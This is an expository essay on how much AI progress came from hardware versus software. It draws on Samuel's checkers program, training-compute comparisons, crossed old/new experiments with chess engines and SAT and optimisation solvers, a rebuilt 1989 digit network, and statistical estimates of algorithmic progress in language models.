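Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reports a 1965 match in which Walter Hellman won all four games played by mail and the program drew one hurried game across the board. In 1966 Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, each played four games against the program, and it lost all eight. Samuel wrote that it could not outplay masters.

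Others were less careful. In 1979 the magazine *Omni* said that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. As late as 1992, when Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had refused to fund his checkers research, the official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

Samuel's program was not a champion, so it does not provide strong evidence that computers of the 1950s and 1960s were sufficient, even for checkers. Chinook, which won the world title in 1994, relied on deep search, large stored tables of solved endings and an evaluation that its programmers had tuned by hand. It therefore needed far more hardware than Samuel had, and it did not use his learning methods.

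### What held the program back

By 1967 Samuel had moved to an IBM 7094 and improved both the search and the scoring. The main improvement to the search was alpha-beta pruning, which saves work by skipping moves that cannot affect the final choice. In the example above, suppose the program has already found that move B is worth 2. It then looks at move A and finds a reply that makes A worth −5. It can ignore every other reply to A, because A is already worse than B.

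A checkers position offers about six moves on average, allowing for forced captures. With alpha-beta pruning and the best move ordering Samuel could find, the search grew as if there were only 2.6. This cuts the work by a factor of about 28 in a search four moves deep and about 4,300 in a search ten moves deep, which makes alpha-beta pruning an early example of a scale-dependent gain. The hardware had improved much less. According to a description from the time, the 7094 could do 15 million additions a minute, or 250,000 a second, about six times the 704's rate of roughly 39,000 instructions a second.

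Samuel also replaced the polynomial with signature tables, an idea of the MIT student Arnold Griffith. In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features, so the polynomial could not express, for example, that a strong back row may matter much more when the opponent controls the centre. With signature tables, the program divided the features into small groups and looked up a value for each combination within a group. In the latest version, 24 features went into six tables, whose results went into further tables to produce a single score.

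Samuel trained the tables on about 250,000 positions from games between masters. The program rated the possible moves in each position and compared its ratings with the move in the book. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

Samuel's results show how a method can limit what more training achieves. He measured agreement with the masters on a scale where 1 means the program always rated the book move above every alternative, and 0 means it rated as many alternatives below the book move as equal to or above it. The polynomial reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and then stopped improving, although training continued to more than 180,000. The signature tables reached 0.27 after only 2,705 moves and kept improving until about 175,000, where they levelled off at 0.48. The tables therefore needed about a nineteenth as many examples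 to match the polynomial's best level. More training would not have taken the polynomial above that level, so beyond it the gain cannot be expressed as a finite ratio of examples.

But better software also required more from the hardware. Larger tables needed much more memory, and learning took longer because the program had to see enough examples of each combination. A learning run took about ten hours, which limited Samuel's search for a better program more than it limited the final program. He wrote that because of the long runs he had not been able to find the best choice of features, the best way to group them or the best size for the tables.

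Samuel did not think cheap computing would solve everything. The rules for guiding the search affected one another, so he could not test them one at a time, and he thought proper tests would take too long even if computer time were free. The checkers experts he consulted, including the best in the world, could not put their knowledge into words that he could program. Most importantly, the program still could not invent its own terms. Samuel had listed this first among its defects, and in 1967 he reported no progress on it.

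### Training compute from 1959 to 2025

The IBM 704 could do up to 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so the program's ten hours of training used at most about 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP. Epoch AI's dataset lists the same figure under the name "Samuel Neural Checkers", although Samuel had decided against neural networks. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch probably did the same calculation.

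The figure measures how much floating-point arithmetic the machine could have done in that time. Samuel stored the board as strings of bits and found the moves of many pieces at once by shifting and comparing these strings. He usually avoided even multiplication. The 704 took about 25 microseconds per instruction, so it ran about 1.4 billion instructions in ten hours, and probably few of them were floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch's data, notes that the figures for some older models count operations on whole numbers instead. The ten hours also exclude the failed attempts. Samuel had his first checkers program working in 1952 and his first learning version in 1955.

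The table compares Epoch's estimates for five systems. The last column shows how long the 704 would take to do the same number of operations at its top speed, ignoring memory limits.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Samuel's | Time on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | 1959 | Checkers | 4.3 × 10^8 | 1 | 10 hours |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 | 42,000 | 48 years |
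| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi and Go | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 290 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Language | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^16 | 5.5 × 10^13 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Language | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^15 years |

As of September 2025, xAI's language model Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training compute. The IBM 704, which ran Samuel's checkers player, would need almost 100,000 times the age of the universe to do that much computation.

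Samuel's whole training run would take a present-day laptop about half a second, if a single processor core carried out its 1.4 billion instructions at three billion a second. At 10^11 useful FLOP/s, the run's 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP would take only about four thousandths of a second, but a laptop reaches such speeds by doing many similar calculations at once, and Samuel's program consisted largely of short steps that depended on one another. Training TD-Gammon would take the same laptop about three minutes at 10^11 FLOP/s.

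Some of the modern figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, one that is based on second-hand reports and could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. That puts GPT-4's training compute between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest value is more than 10^15 times the figure for Samuel's program.

The AlphaZero figure may have a different problem, because it probably leaves out most of the self-play through which Google DeepMind trained the program. Epoch lists 5,064 processors for AlphaZero. The estimate of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP works out to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP per processor, which a processor doing 10^13 FLOP/s would finish in 36 minutes. AlphaZero trained for many hours, and most of its processors spent that time playing the games it learned from. Samuel's ten hours include all of his program's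 self-play, so counting all of AlphaZero's too would widen the gap between them.

Training compute has grown much faster in recent years than it did for most of this period. In a 2022 study, Epoch AI found that the training compute of important systems doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months from around 2010. Epoch has more recently estimated that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, or doubles every five to six months.

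A factor of 10^18 is about sixty doublings. At those rates, roughly thirty occurred in the fifty years before 2010 and another thirty in the fifteen years after. Cheaper computing could account for most of the earlier growth. Since 2010, developers have also bought far more chips, and xAI used about 200,000 for Grok 4.

### Ideas that came before the machines

Samuel's work gives some support to the view that computing power was the missing part. By 1959 he had a program that played against itself, learned to evaluate positions and used search to correct its evaluations. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, also learned by comparing its evaluations of successive positions, much as Samuel's program did with delta. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, it played 300,000 games against itself in a month. TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human players. Like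 Samuel's program, AlphaZero learns from search, training its network to predict which moves the search will prefer. If these ideas were available in 1959 and produced great players only decades later, then computing power looks like what changed. Sutton describes this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*.

But Samuel did not have all the ideas that modern systems use. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero use neural networks with hidden layers, which form their own features from the raw position. Samuel had failed to make his program do this. Researchers usually train such networks with back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It became widely known in 1986.

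Epoch estimates that the 1986 back-propagation experiments used 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP, only about one and a half times as much as Samuel's training. The 704 could have done that many operations in about 16 hours, so the speed of the machines did not prevent a demonstration of back-propagation in 1959. By Moravec's argument about trial and error, slow machines may still have delayed its discovery.

Back-propagation alone would not have been enough to produce a strong player, because training TD-Gammon on a 704 would have taken 48 years. A researcher in 1959 who knew about back-propagation could have used that machine to show that a small network learns its own features, but could not have trained a network like TD-Gammon. Samuel lacked both an important idea and the computing power to get much out of it, so the history of game-playing programs doesn't fit well with the view that hardware alone or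 software alone is the bottleneck.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software. TD-Gammon had 42,000 times as much training compute as Samuel's program, but it also had a better method and a game that was easier to learn by self-play. The dice in backgammon expose a program to a wide variety of positions, while a checkers program can keep repeating the same few lines of play. Language models differ from Samuel's program even more. Samuel's program adjusted the weights of 16 terms at a time to play one game, while GPT-4 learned to write about almost any subject. The factor of 10^18 doesn't measure how much computation better checkers or a given level of intelligence requires. Samuel's polynomial stopped improving early, so running it for 10^18 times as long would not have produced a checkers champion, let alone a language model.

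A fairer test would give a modern programmer the same machine and the same task. To test the training claim, the new program would have to learn checkers from scratch within 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP, which is very little for a neural network. A network with 32 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 660 connections and takes about 4,000 FLOP to learn from one position. It could learn from about 110,000 positions, or 1,600 games of the length Samuel recorded, if it used no computation for search. A clever programmer might do better with another method, perhaps by having the program learn from masters' games, as Samuel's did in 1967.

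To test whether the 704 could run a strong enough program, a programmer could train the evaluation function on any modern computer and copy only the finished weights to the 704. The program would then have to beat masters while examining a few thousand positions per move. Chess programmers have tried something similar with old computers.

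## Experiments that run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play one another. Its top rating rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts at about four years of ordinary progress. That year the association began testing some programs on a faster computer with more memory, and a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the two causes using two other rating lists whose organisers had kept the same computers. Rybka produced a large jump on those lists too, so better software caused part of the jump on the Swedish list. Faster hardware also contributed, because the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points.

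A crossed experiment separates the effects of software and hardware by running an old program and a new program on both an old machine and a new one. Comparing the two programs on the same machine shows the effect of better software, and comparing the two machines on the same program shows the effect of faster hardware.

The measured gain from software can depend on whether the programs are compared on an old machine or a new one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good experiment of this kind. He wanted to separate better software and bigger computers from a third factor, software that is better only because it suits bigger computers. Suppose a new chess engine can beat an old one with 1% of an old machine's computing power, but the old engine would need 10,000 times a new machine's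 power to match the new engine running on that machine. The software gain is then a factor of 100 on the old machine and 10,000 on the new one, and the larger gain is available only with the better hardware.

### Modern chess software on old computers

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and 500 points gives about 95%.

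Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had thirty 120 MHz processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and could search about 200 million positions a second. A common home computer that year had one 300 MHz Pentium II.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong user called hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that does not use a neural network, would have played on a home computer of the 1990s. To simulate old machines, hippke limited the number of positions the program could search and had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older engines. Hippke then used published benchmarks to work out roughly which computers could search that many positions. By this method, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 486 home computer from 1994.

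A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), corrected the date. hippke used measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on particular processors instead of general figures for processor speed. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, while the PC engines of the time did not reach it until about 2006. For home computers, better software was equivalent to about nine years of hardware progress.

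The follow-up also gives Stockfish's rating each time hippke halved its search. The table shows every fourth halving.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost over the last four halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Cutting Stockfish's search by a factor of 256, from 17.5 million positions to 68,300, lowered its rating by 500 points, with most of the loss in the second half of the reduction. Cutting the search by another factor of 16 lowered the rating by almost 900 more. Extra computing power therefore helps a very slow machine a great deal but a fast one only a little. At the top of the table, doubling the search adds only 14 points.

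The dates are less certain than the ratings. According to the follow-up, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8. At three minutes a move, a normal pace in serious tournaments, it would search about 1.1 million positions per move, which corresponds to a rating of 3,205 in the table. A 386 from 1989, at 1,000 positions a second, would search 180,000 and reach about 3,000. By these figures, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level well before 1997, unless those machines' small memories severely weakened it. Matching speeds to early years could be off by a factor of a few, according to the follow-up, but this discrepancy is larger. Engines also earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so a 2,850 on their list may not represent quite the same strength as Kasparov's 2,850.

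Whichever of the possible dates is right, an ordinary home computer of 1997 could have run a program that played chess as well as the world champion, but nobody had written one. Stockfish 8 needed to search roughly 90,000 positions a move to reach Kasparov's level. Deep Blue could search 36 billion in three minutes, or 400,000 times as many. This ratio does not measure the reduction in computation, because the two programs did different amounts of work on each position. Still, IBM clearly used special hardware to make up for ideas that programmers found later.

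### Old chess software on modern computers

The reverse test, running an old program on a new machine, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first chose Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest between 1980 and 2005, and played it against Stockfish 14 on the same modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. That score showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much, so it could not be used to measure how much extra computing power Rebel needed.

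hippke then used two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. To play on equal terms with Stockfish 13, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. In the same eight years, good processors for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so software supplied about five-eighths of the combined improvement.

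Ratings give a wider range of estimates. With 8 times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on a public list that compares many engines, so hardware would explain half of the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests they are 631 points apart, so the share would be 30%. The team's figure is higher because it tests new versions against old ones, and a slightly better search wins more reliably against a similar program than against unrelated ones. hippke's 189 points also came from games between Stockfish versions, so 631 is probably the fairer comparison. The factor of 32 avoids this problem because it comes from finding the point at which the two versions play equally well.

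Every game in this test lasted 30 seconds or less; hippke expected longer games to give a similar result but did not play any. Extra search adds fewer points as the search grows, so Stockfish 3 might need a different multiple to catch up in a game of several hours.

Stockfish has also used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. The factor of 32 includes only the computing power that Stockfish 13 uses during a game, not what its developers used to train the network.

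### Software that suits bigger machines

These tests answer only part of Christiano's question, because hippke did not run one match that Christiano's design required. In that match, a 1990s engine would run on the machine its programmers had in mind, against a modern engine with less and less computing power. Stockfish 8 dates from when home computers were hundreds of times faster than in 1997, and it still plays very well at 1997 speeds, so most of its advantage over older engines can't depend on modern hardware. However, hippke found in 2020 that its lead shrank on machines as slow as a 386.

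Engines also differ in how much they gain from extra speed. hippke compared Stockfish 8 with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. The gain from doubling the search fell below 70 points at about 1 million positions a move for Stockfish, but only above 4 million for Houdini. Developers play most of their test games at high speed because they need thousands of games to check each change. hippke thought that nobody tunes engines for searches below a few million positions.

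New software can also depend on new machines for memory. Modern engines store positions they have already searched in a large table in memory, but hippke found that its size changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points. A commenter on Christiano's post objected, however, that the versions with a neural network need more memory than a computer had in 1997. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor, even though networks of this kind outperform the older type of engine on modern hardware.

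### Logic problems

Chess is only one game, and its programs have been tuned for an unusually long time. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested both old and new programs on both old and new machines, using a more general problem called satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs.

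Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 each ran on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems that a solver in each group solved, followed by the number that at least one of the three solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
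| Old solvers | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| New solvers | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new one, and the two groups tied at 124 when the researchers combined the results within each group. Twenty years of software progress and twenty years of hardware progress therefore improved performance by about the same amount.

Starting from 87 solved problems, better software and better hardware each added 37 on their own, but together they added 111, as the bottom right of the table shows. Part of the extra gain may come from the choice of problems, since many may need slightly more than either improvement could supply alone. Some of it also seems to come from the solvers. MapleSat19, which had won an international competition in 2019, solved the most problems of the six on the new computer (195), but fewer on the old one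 than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its designers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

How much a faster computer helps also depends on the program it runs. Grasp, the oldest solver in the experiment, solved 73 problems within the time limit on the old computer and 76 on the one twenty years newer, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The researchers also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to compare methods from different periods. His version of a method from the early 1960s solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. His version of clause learning, which lets a solver record why an attempt failed so that it doesn't repeat the mistake, went from 31 to 98.

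### Planning problems

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) examines solvers, software that airlines, factories and power companies use for planning. In a linear program, the solver looks for the best values of many quantities within given limits, such as the cheapest mix of fuels that meets demand. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send. This makes the problem much harder, because the solver may have to search a huge number of combinations.

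To measure the speedup from hardware, they ran identical old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern desktop, which was about 20 times faster. To measure the speedup from software, they ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern desktop and took the fastest time from each generation for each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Software therefore contributed less than hardware to the speedup on linear programs but more on mixed-integer ones.

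However, the factor of 50 counts only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver in 24 hours on the modern desktop. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. The speed-up on these problems can't be calculated without assuming how long the old solvers would have needed. If unsolved problems are counted as taking the full time limit, the speed-up over the whole collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Adding penalties for unsolved problems can raise it above 8,000. Rebel's thousand losses in chess raise the same difficulty.

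More computing power would not have helped the old solvers with many of the problems they failed to solve. Running for 24 hours instead of 2 let them solve only 14 more. The new solvers succeed mostly because they avoid searching. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 branches and took 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the new one examined a single branch and finished in under three seconds on the desktop. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in this 43,725-fold speedup.

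The comparison may still favour the new software. Its developers had years to tune it on some of the test problems, and the researchers left out mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. The comparison may also understate what hardware can do for programs written with it in mind. Old code gains almost nothing from extra processor cores, and as of 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors. Researchers have since written some that do. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports that its solver for graphics processors is about three to four times as fast as an earlier one of the same kind, at moderate accuracy.

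Other estimates of software progress in this field are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up in mixed-integer solvers from software alone between 1991 and 2015, compared with about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives a 3.5-million-fold speed-up from software between 1990 and 2019. Part of the difference arises because Koch and colleagues start after the late 1990s, when programmers added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers, and a single new version ran almost ten times faster. The idea for some of these cuts dates from the 1950s, about forty years before programmers turned it into good software.

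*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) says, in its summary of earlier work, that better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. The factor of 3.5 million (a doubling about every 16 months) and Stockfish's improvement (a doubling about every 19 months) both fit that range. The factor of 50 represents slower progress, with a doubling every three and a half years, and progress in linear programming was slower still.

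### Grace's wider survey

Grace compared hardware and software progress in SAT solving, chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She estimated that the gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of them from hardware.

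Most of this evidence is historical. Grace usually subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement and attributed the rest to software, so any error in the hardware estimate caused an opposite error in the software estimate. For chess, some of the hardware estimates came from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, each looking a different number of moves ahead. Each extra move added about 200 rating points until the program reached 2,000, and fewer after that. Two writers on computer chess later applied the 200-point figure to all the progress from 1978 to 1989. This left almost no improvement from software in those eleven years, which Grace found implausible. Where she could compare programs on equal hardware, software clearly mattered. Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program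 in 2006.

Grace warned that people tend to publish figures for fields that have improved quickly. In SAT competitions, where organisers choose the problems before they know the results, repeated problems took about 19% less time each year. Surveys that selected problems afterwards to illustrate progress showed much faster improvement. Times also improved more on harder problems, by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second. Harder problems use more computation, so this is weak evidence that the benefit of better algorithms grows with scale.

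Historical records can fail to separate the effects of hardware and software. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power increased ten-thousandfold, but Grace could not tell how much of the gain in factoring was due to hardware.

### A neural network from 1989

The programs in these experiments mostly carry out searches that people designed, whereas most of what a neural network can do comes from training. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, and the training took three days on a Sun workstation. By the usual rule, the training used about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, or 150 times as much as Samuel's ten-hour run.

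Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* turns his experiment into a set of exercises for students. The original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the 1989 workstation. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. The faster machine explains little of that difference, because doing the same calculations faster doesn't change the answers.

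Karpathy then kept the size of the network and the number of images fixed and added methods developed since 1989. A better way of measuring errors during training and a better rule for adjusting the parameters reduced the mistakes to 72. Randomly shifting the training images by a pixel to add variety reduced them to 43. He got down to 32 by using a simpler function inside each unit and adding dropout, which switches off some units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them.

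Modern methods therefore removed about 60% of the errors. The improved network takes no longer to read a digit, but training it takes almost four times as long, or about twelve days on the hardware of 1989. That was practical, so the hardware of 1989 could have trained a much better system for this small task than the one people built. Few experiments test the training claim this directly.

Karpathy also tried several other modern ideas, including a tiny version of the transformer, but they did not help. Some methods that matter greatly today, such as those that keep very deep networks stable during training, are useful only in larger networks. Training the original network on about seven times as many images reduced its mistakes from 82 to 54, and adding the modern methods that did help reduced them to 24. Karpathy concluded that any large further gain would have required a bigger network,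 and therefore a bigger computer.

### A language model on a Pentium II

In December 2024, according to TechSpot, the company EXO Labs showed a language model running on a Windows 98 computer. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports that the machine had a Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory, and cost £118.88 on eBay. It used about 700 lines of Karpathy's code to run small models he had trained to write simple children's stories. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, faster than most people read, and a model with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second.

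Yeo (2025) ran the smaller model on a 486 from the early 1990s at about two tokens a second. A desktop from 2024 reached 927 tokens a second, but that was less than three times the speed of a laptop from 2004. The program runs under DOS on one processor core and doesn't use newer instructions, so it left most of the desktop's computing capacity unused.

A home computer of 1998 was therefore fast enough to write a short story with a neural network, but it lacked the trained model. The stories are very simple, though, and larger models run much more slowly. EXO Labs estimated that Llama 3.2 1B, a small modern model with about a billion parameters, would produce one token every 108 seconds on the Pentium II. At that rate, a 100-word answer would take about four hours.

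Training these models on the same machine would be much harder than running them. Suppose each story model has to learn from 500 million tokens, and training takes three times as much computation per token as running. At the speeds EXO Labs measured, the Pentium II would take a little over a year to train the model with 260,000 parameters and 46 years to train the one with 15 million. Training the larger model would also need more memory than the machine has, because the usual method stores four numbers for each parameter, or 240 megabytes in all. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to nine trillion tokens, which would take the Pentium II tens of millions of years.

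Even the training text for the story models depended on modern hardware. Researchers generated the stories with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they wanted a large collection that used only words a small child would know. A programmer in 1998 with Karpathy's code and a year to spare would still have needed somebody to write hundreds of millions of words of suitable stories.

Running a finished program on an old machine doesn't show whether the program could have been developed on that machine. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Old Go programs cannot match it even on large clusters of computers. The commenter credited KataGo's advantage mainly to hardware, because training its network on processors from twenty years earlier would have been implausible.

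Stockfish 8 has no neural network, but its developers also relied on fast machines, because they tested each change to the program over thousands of games. A good home processor from 2021 searches about 560 times as many positions a second as a Pentium III from 1999, so a test that takes an hour on the newer machine would have taken more than three weeks on the older one.

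## Statistical estimates of how fast machine-learning algorithms improve

Crossed experiments are difficult with large neural networks because they require repeating the training as well as running the finished program. Researchers have mostly used existing records instead. They collect each published model's release date, training compute and score on some test, then fit a curve that predicts the score from the compute and the date.

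The simplest curve of this kind is

S = k × log₁₀(C) + b × t

Ten times the training compute adds k points to the score, and a year of better methods adds b points at the same compute. If the best fit gives k = 10 and b = 5, two years of better methods add as many points as a tenfold increase in compute, so one year is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A developer can therefore match last year's score with a bit less than a third of the compute. In general, the yearly factor is 10^(b/k).

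### The first estimates

In the best-known early study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt popular image-recognition models and measured, without fitting a curve, how much training compute each one needed to match AlexNet's performance. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. This directly supports the waste claim, since about 98% of AlexNet's training compute was unnecessary by 2019 standards. Only comparison with later methods could begin to show how much compute the 2019 methods wasted.

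*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, applied the statistical method to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The scores measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia articles and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. The formula had separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and it assumed that better methods made each parameter and each token of training text more effective by a constant percentage every year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the scores of models they had left out of the fit.

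"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of roughly 3 a year. The published version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly factors from 64 down to less than 1.5.

If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. This is the study's most quoted number, but the researchers warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Such a comparison would need a model trained with 2014 methods and an enormous amount of compute, which nobody had a reason to train.

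Over the same nine years, the compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, compared with 14 doublings from better methods. The researchers also divided up the improvement using Shapley values, which credit each factor with its average effect over all the orders in which the changes could have happened. By this measure, better algorithms account for 5 to 40% of the gains between pairs of well-known models, and larger models and more data account for the rest. Algorithms account for about a third of the improvement from a simple network of 2012 to a transformer of 2018, but only 7% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3. The researchers found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so they think this share fell mainly because developers bought compute faster.

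These percentages describe what developers did, so they are weak evidence about whether an additional dollar is better spent on compute or research. If a company increases its compute a millionfold, much of its progress will come from compute, even if another dollar spent on research would have achieved more.

The method measures a decade of progress better than it measures the contribution of a single innovation. For the transformer, it gives a compute-equivalent gain of a factor of about 7 at the scale of the largest recent models, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown had found a 61-fold gain over an older network in a translation test.

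### Estimates for recent models

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a test that distinguishes between the models of 2020 may not distinguish between those of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both.

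Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units. The most capable models gained about 0.30 units a year that compute did not explain. That gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6, each year.

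The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the effect of compute. The first Llama family gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models so much less, and they trust that estimate less than the other two. Each family has only four models, so twelve models determine much of the result.

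By their figures, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would account for 0.30 units of that, or slightly more than half, though the 0.30 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. This is a larger share than the earlier study attributed to algorithms, but that study measured text prediction before 2023, while this one uses benchmarks and includes some gains from post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text.

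A simpler method gives faster rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For a series of levels on the index, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level fell over time. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

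The estimates for individual levels range from about 2 to 30,000 a year, which shows how little data some of them rest on. The factor of 30,000 is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, according to the available estimates. The difference arose because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week. A few outliers cannot explain the whole result, however, because when Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model trained with a great deal of compute, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

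Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. Scher's overall estimate, which takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

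### Reaching an old level and advancing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best systems would become each year if developers' compute stayed fixed. In the simple formula above, k and b determine both, because the formula assumes that a better method raises every model's score by the same amount, which is not true of all real methods.

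In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. In a study of catch-up progress, which measures the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model, this would count as a saving of more than thirtyfold. But someone had to train BERT first, and the 3% excludes that compute. The saving doesn't let a developer with BERT's compute budget improve on BERT by the same factor.

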